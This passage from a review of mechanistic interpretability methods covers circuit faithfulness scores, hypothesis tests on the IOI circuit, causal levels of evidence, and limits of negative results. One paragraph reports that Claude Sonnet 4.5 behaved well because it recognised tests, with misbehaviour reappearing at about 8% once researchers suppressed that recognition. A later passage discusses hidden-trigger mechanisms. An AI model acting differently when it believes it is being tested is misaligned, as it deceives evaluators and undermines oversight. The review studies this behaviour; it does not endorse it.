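For IOI in GPT-2 small, certifying an average recovery of at least 0.90 took 102 trials for a circuit of 13 heads and 110 for a circuit of just three Name Mover Heads. These numbers are low because the method used narrows its interval for the average quickly when the scores vary little. A simpler method needed 1,875 trials for the 13 heads and failed to certify the three within 2,000.

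Asiaee needed 110 trials for three heads in GPT-2 small, while He and colleagues needed a median of 93,916. The numbers differ because the two claims are about different heads and different scores. Asiaee measured average recovery, which was 0.964, comfortably above the threshold. He and colleagues counted how often the answer switched, and their rate was only just above 90%. Both claims can be true, because the S-Inhibition Heads and the Name Mover Heads act at different stages of the same computation.

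The choice of interventions can matter more than the choice of score. Asiaee also tested simplified versions of a network that classifies handwritten digits, including one that kept 256 of the 512 units in a hidden layer. Each trial replaced some of those units' values with values from another image, in both the original and the simplified network, and checked whether the two networks made the same prediction. When each unit had a 10% chance of being replaced, the networks agreed 99% of the time, and 64 trials were enough to certify at least 90% agreement. When the chance was 50%, they agreed only 69% of the time.

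Both figures are correct, and more trials would not make them converge. Asiaee says the method addresses *estimation* (how accurately we know a score), not *identification* (whether the explanation captures the network's causal structure).

*Certified Circuits* (2026) modifies a circuit search so that its decision about each component provably stays the same under a limited number of edits to the dataset. This makes the search more stable, but a stable circuit may still be a poor explanation. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* uses software to verify a circuit's behaviour over a whole continuous region of inputs instead of a sample. This is a much stronger guarantee than success on 90% of prompts, but the experiments cover standard vision models, not language models.

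### Tests that presume the circuit is good

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, take nearly the opposite approach to a certificate. Their three strictest tests start from the assumption that a circuit is ideal and look for evidence against it:

- **Equivalence.** The circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to outperform each other on a prompt.
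- **Independence.** With the circuit knocked out, the remaining network's performance should be statistically unrelated to the full model's.
- **Minimality.** Every connection in the circuit should matter more than connections added at random.

The two circuits that Shi and colleagues took from compiled programs passed all three tests. A circuit for copying repeated text passed independence and minimality, and one for completing Python docstrings passed only minimality. The GPT-2 small circuits for IOI and Greater-Than failed all three.

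Failing a test is evidence against a circuit, but passing may only mean that there was too little data. In the equivalence test, Shi and colleagues allow the circuit to outperform the full model on 40% to 60% of prompts. A circuit that does so on 13 of 20 prompts passes, because a true rate of 60% could easily produce that result. A circuit that does so on 1,300 of 2,000 fails, although the rate is the same 65%. With a certificate, too little data instead means that the researcher can't yet accept the claim. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often their equivalence and independence tests miss a real defect.

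The equivalence test also ignores the size of the differences. A circuit that is far better than the model on half the prompts and far worse on the other half would pass, while one that is slightly worse on every prompt would fail.

The more flexible tests compare a circuit with random ones. In the sufficiency test, a circuit must be more faithful than at least 96 of 100 sampled random circuits to show, at the 5% level, that it is more faithful than over 90% of all random circuits. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. This is good evidence that they are not arbitrary subsets, but random circuits are a weak comparison because they may lack a connection that the task needs.

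The same circuits also contain unnecessary parts. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections from the IOI circuit and about half from the Greater-Than circuit with little effect on faithfulness.

For both tasks, knocking out the circuit did more damage than knocking out the entire model when Shi and colleagues replaced activations with values from another prompt, but not when they used zeros. They conclude that the damage from a knockout isn't enough to judge a circuit, and a larger sample would only measure that damage more precisely.

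## What may a researcher claim from output evidence?

Some researchers accept an explanation if it lets them predict and control a model's behaviour within a stated range, even if another mechanism would explain the behaviour equally well there. Others argue that a claim about what the model computes, or how it will act in new conditions, needs evidence that rules out the other mechanisms.

### Judging an explanation by its use

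Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains why the company's interpretability team stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team now measures progress with proxy tasks, which are measurable problems in today's models that stand in for a research aim nobody can test yet. One such task is uncovering a goal that other researchers deliberately trained into a model.

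The main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, but only because the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well to pass them. When Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the activations associated with recognising a test and subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. They had derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts and understood very little of what was happening inside the model.

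Even this result holds only if subtracting the vector didn't make the model misbehave by damaging something unrelated. If it did, the 8% wouldn't show how the model acts when it does not classify its situation as a test. Google DeepMind calls ruling out such side effects a core difficulty.

Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, wants both practical results and deep causal theories. Potts concedes that interpretability had no safety success to cite. When GPT-4o began flattering its users excessively, for example, people noticed from its behaviour, and as far as the public knows, no circuit analysis helped to fix it. Potts wrote this before Google DeepMind described the Sonnet 4.5 case, which is arguably such a success. To assess a model's risks in the near term, Potts would put most of the effort into adversarial testing of its behaviour, but expects such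 tests to fail eventually, which is why the theories matter. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* similarly objected that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be useful.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers should judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. Biologists similarly study cells, organs and whole animals without treating one level as the true one.

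Rival explanations can both be right if they describe one computation at different levels of detail. But the two readings of the XOR network predict different outputs after the same patch to neuron 2a, so at least one of them is wrong about the patch's effect.

### Matching the claim to the experiment

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims using a hierarchy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Its example is a model that refuses harmful requests.

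| Level | Question | What a "yes" supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do these activations predict refusal? | A probe can read refusal from this layer | Whether the layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does changing them change how often the model refuses? | The change works under the tested conditions | Whether this is the only mechanism, or works on new attacks |
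| Counterfactual | On this prompt, where the model complied, would changing them have made it refuse? | The change would have worked on this run | Whether it works on other prompts |

Evidence from one level doesn't establish a claim at a higher one. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that readers could take roughly half to mean more than the evidence supported. They call these gaps between claim and evidence only potential, because the count depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates".

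They also describe counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too pessimistic for a network with open weights, because a researcher can run the same prompt with and without a change to the activations. It is harder to decide whether later components should be allowed to respond to the change, and to know whether the change corresponds to the concept in the claim.

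Their reply to the pragmatists is stronger. Success on a proxy task supports a broader claim only if it rules out mechanisms that would pass the proxy but fail at the real goal. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions of lying, which could score very well on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception.

Both sides cite the same kind of failure. A sparse autoencoder represents a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Google DeepMind expected probes built on these features to work better on new kinds of data, but they mostly didn't. It takes this as an argument for proxy tasks, because a task exposed the problem. Joshi and colleagues say the failure was predictable, because the training data had never determined which features should generalise.

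### The IOI circuit on new prompts

In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) give a real case in which two mechanisms agree on the original inputs and diverge on new ones. The wrong name appears twice in every prompt, and they ran the IOI circuit on prompts that also repeat the right name, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary smiled. John gave a drink to". Wang and colleagues had tried similar prompts on the full model but not on the circuit.

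| Appearances of the right name | Full model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit ÷ model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (original task) | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| 2 | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| 3 | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

Discarding every repeated name leaves no answer in the last two rows. The full model still scores the right name higher, but the margin shrinks each time that name is repeated. The circuit's margin is about as large when the name appears three times as when it appears once.

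The ablation causes this difference. In the isolated circuit, averages have replaced every input to the duplicate-detecting heads except the one from the second "John". Those heads can't detect that "Mary" is repeated too, so the circuit always suppresses "John". It therefore behaves as if it followed the alternative rule mentioned earlier, discarding the name just before "gave". In the intact model, one of the S-Inhibition Heads splits its attention between the two repeated names.

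When Nainani and colleagues searched for circuits on the new prompts, they found all the heads from the original circuit, with extra connections from the added words. The connections overlapped with the original circuit's by 92% for prompts with two mentions and 85% for prompts with three.

By the practical standard, the circuit explains the original prompts well but the others poorly. This is harmless if everyone remembers which prompts the explanation covers, but the score of 0.895 does not show where that range ends. Under the stricter standard, researchers could not have claimed that the isolated circuit works as the model does until someone had ruled out the other rule. But researchers can only rule out alternatives they have thought of, and they can never be sure they have thought of them all.

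Both standards call for the same experiment, on a prompt where the rules disagree, but they differ over what a researcher may claim before running it. The practical standard is enough for a claim about the original templates, but not for a claim about how the model works or what it will do with a third "Mary".

### Stating the assumptions

A researcher who can't list every rival explanation can still say what must be true for the conclusion to follow. Lin and Liu call these conditions identification assumptions. They want every paper that makes a causal claim to say in its abstract that the claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, and number its assumptions. They also want the paper to test or stress at least one assumption and explain how the conclusion would change if the assumptions failed. For IOI, they list three: the circuit contains every route the model uses for the task,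 patching doesn't activate a parallel circuit, and logit difference captures the behaviour.

The main audit covered ten papers, chosen by hand and coded by one person. Six discussed their assumptions in part and four not at all. None included a test that could have refuted an assumption, though three had a partial sensitivity analysis. Five treated a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without distinguishing the score from the claim. Three made that distinction in part, and the two that made it clearly were studies of how such scores fail.

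In a larger audit of 30 papers, two people coded only titles, abstracts and publication details. Between 19 and 26 papers treated a score as causal support, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements. Lin and Liu also report that none of the 30 had a section on identification assumptions, but this figure is almost worthless because an abstract is unlikely to mention one.

Lin and Liu are also unfair to the IOI paper. Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 heads and ran a completeness test that directly addresses the worry about parallel circuits, but Lin and Liu say that they patched ten heads and never engaged with that worry. Lin and Liu's proposal is still a good one. It would take authors about a page, and readers would no longer have to guess what a score is supposed to prove.

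### Checking the steps as well as the output

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, test an explanation's internal steps directly. They treat the explanation as a program with one step for each stage of the network. The researcher supplies two translations for each stage: $\alpha_i$ turns activations into the program's symbols, and $\gamma_i$ turns symbols back into activations. The explanation then has to satisfy four axioms:

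| | Run the program from the start | Run one step of it |
|---|---|---|
| Does it predict the network's internal state? | Prefix equivalence | Component equivalence |
| Does the output stay the same if the program's result replaces the network's? | Prefix replaceability | Component replaceability |

For example, component equivalence requires

$$\alpha_i(t_i(a)) = h_i(\alpha_{i-1}(a))$$

where $a$ is the activation entering stage $i$, $t_i$ is what the network does to it, and $h_i$ is the program's step. Each axiom may fail on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs. Running the program from the start matters because errors accumulate. If ten steps are each right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, all ten are right only 60% of the time.

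Palumbo and colleagues applied this to a two-layer transformer that decides whether a logical formula can be true. Each formula has up to five variables, so it has at most 32 true/false assignments. In their explanation, the first layer reads the formula's clauses, 34 neurons in the second layer test groups of assignments, and the model outputs "satisfiable" if any of them fires.

They compared two accounts of when a neuron fires. In the simple account, it fires if any assignment on its list makes the formula true. The complex account also allows conditions such as one assignment making the formula true while another does not. The figures are upper confidence limits.

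| | Simple account | Complex account |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas where it gets the neurons' states wrong | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| Formulas where substituting it changes the output | 0.29% | 1.28% |

A researcher who looked only at outputs would pick the simple account, although it is much worse at describing the neurons. Many of the account's errors don't change the output, because one firing neuron is enough to produce the answer. If three neurons fire and the account predicts only two, the answer is the same.

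The axioms depend heavily on the translations, though. To get the low output errors, Palumbo and colleagues had to put the firing neurons back at an artificially high activation. Without this, the substitution changed up to 13.5% of outputs for the simple account and 24.9% for the complex one. They also tested a published explanation of modular addition. It matched perfectly when they counted intermediate values with the same downstream effects as equal, but the error limit was 100% when they rounded those values to one decimal place. Comparing values by their effects brings back some of the weakness of an output-based metric.

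### What each claim needs

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Strongest justified wording |
|---|---|---|
| The outputs agree | Scores on new prompts, with a stated metric and ablation | "On prompts like these, the circuit's answers match the model's 99% of the time." |
| The subset suffices | Similar results when researchers replace the rest of the network in several reasonable ways | "These heads can produce the behaviour, given the parts we left running." |
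| The subset is necessary | A much larger loss than from removing random sets of the same size, checked prompt by prompt | "Without these heads, the model usually fails on these prompts." |
| The intact model uses it | Recordings from ordinary runs, patches that keep to normal values and routes, and a search for backups | "In ordinary runs, later heads read this signal, and changing it changes the answer. Other parts may contribute." |
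| The model follows this algorithm | A check of each step, and inputs on which rival algorithms give different answers | "The model's steps match this algorithm on the inputs we tested, and these named rivals do not." |
| The model has no such mechanism | A search over relevant inputs and joint ablations, using a method that finds planted examples | "We found no mechanism of this kind with an effect above this size." |

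A circuit can pass the tests for sufficiency and necessity without being *the* mechanism. The two nearly separate IOI circuits that Chen and colleagues found in GPT-2 were each sufficient. Yet removing either one reduced the model's accuracy to about 46%, no better than guessing between two names, even though most of the other circuit was still in place.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) recommends checking how the signal travels through the unmodified model before claiming that the model uses a feature. If the signal doesn't travel by the claimed route, the researcher should weaken the claim, even if the feature has a convincing label and changing it changes the output.

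### Why unchanged outputs do not show absence

Suppose a researcher suspects that some neurons respond to a secret phrase. Ablating them leaves the output unchanged on 1,000 random prompts. If none of those prompts contains the phrase, the neurons had nothing to respond to, so removing them could not have changed the output.

The result does support the narrower claim, with 95% confidence, that the ablation affects at most about 0.3% of prompts of this kind. If it affected a larger share $p$, the chance of seeing no change in 1,000 such prompts would be $(1-p)^{1000}$, which is below 5%. The ablation could still affect prompts containing a phrase that occurs once in a million prompts, and someone who knows the phrase can use it every time.

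A larger sample won't reveal an internal effect if a backup component takes over, another effect cancels it or the metric is too coarse to detect it. Lin and Liu add that ablating one part may have no effect because the model spreads the information across many parts. Outputs can also mislead in practice, as when Sonnet 4.5 showed 0% misbehaviour until researchers changed its activations.

A negative result is much more convincing if the same method can find a mechanism that researchers have deliberately trained into a similar model. Bayat Makou and colleagues ran such a control with two trained-in rules. Even with this control, the negative result is evidence only about mechanisms like the ones trained in.

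### Rewriting an IOI claim

*The Five Validity Types*, an online guide to evaluating circuits, gives "the model uses this circuit for IOI" as an example of a claim that goes beyond ablation evidence. Wang and colleagues were more careful, writing that their circuit "completes the bulk of this task". A version that the evidence supports is longer:

On sentences from 15 templates that repeat one of two names, 26 attention heads recover 87% of GPT-2 small's average logit difference between the names. The test keeps all MLPs running and replaces the other heads' outputs with averages over sentences with three unrelated names. Other ablation settings give scores from below zero to above 100%. Tests of individual heads suggest that the model detects the repeated name and attends less to it, but the isolated circuit does not match the model's outputs when both names are repeated. Backup heads can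 perform part of the task, and circuits with very different connections also choose the right name.

Researchers need to name the metric because a different one gives a more favorable figure. Using resampling, Geng and colleagues found that the published circuit gave the same answer as the model 99% of the time on new prompts.

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) finds that IOI circuits in GPT-2 small also differ between templates. Even circuits with 6,000 connections, about a fifth of those possible, had an average unfaithfulness above 0.2. More sentences from the same 15 templates wouldn't show whether the claim holds for other wordings.

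A researcher can't fit all of this in an abstract, but can still write that "26 attention heads recover most of GPT-2 small's preference for the right name on template sentences when the other heads' outputs are replaced by their averages".
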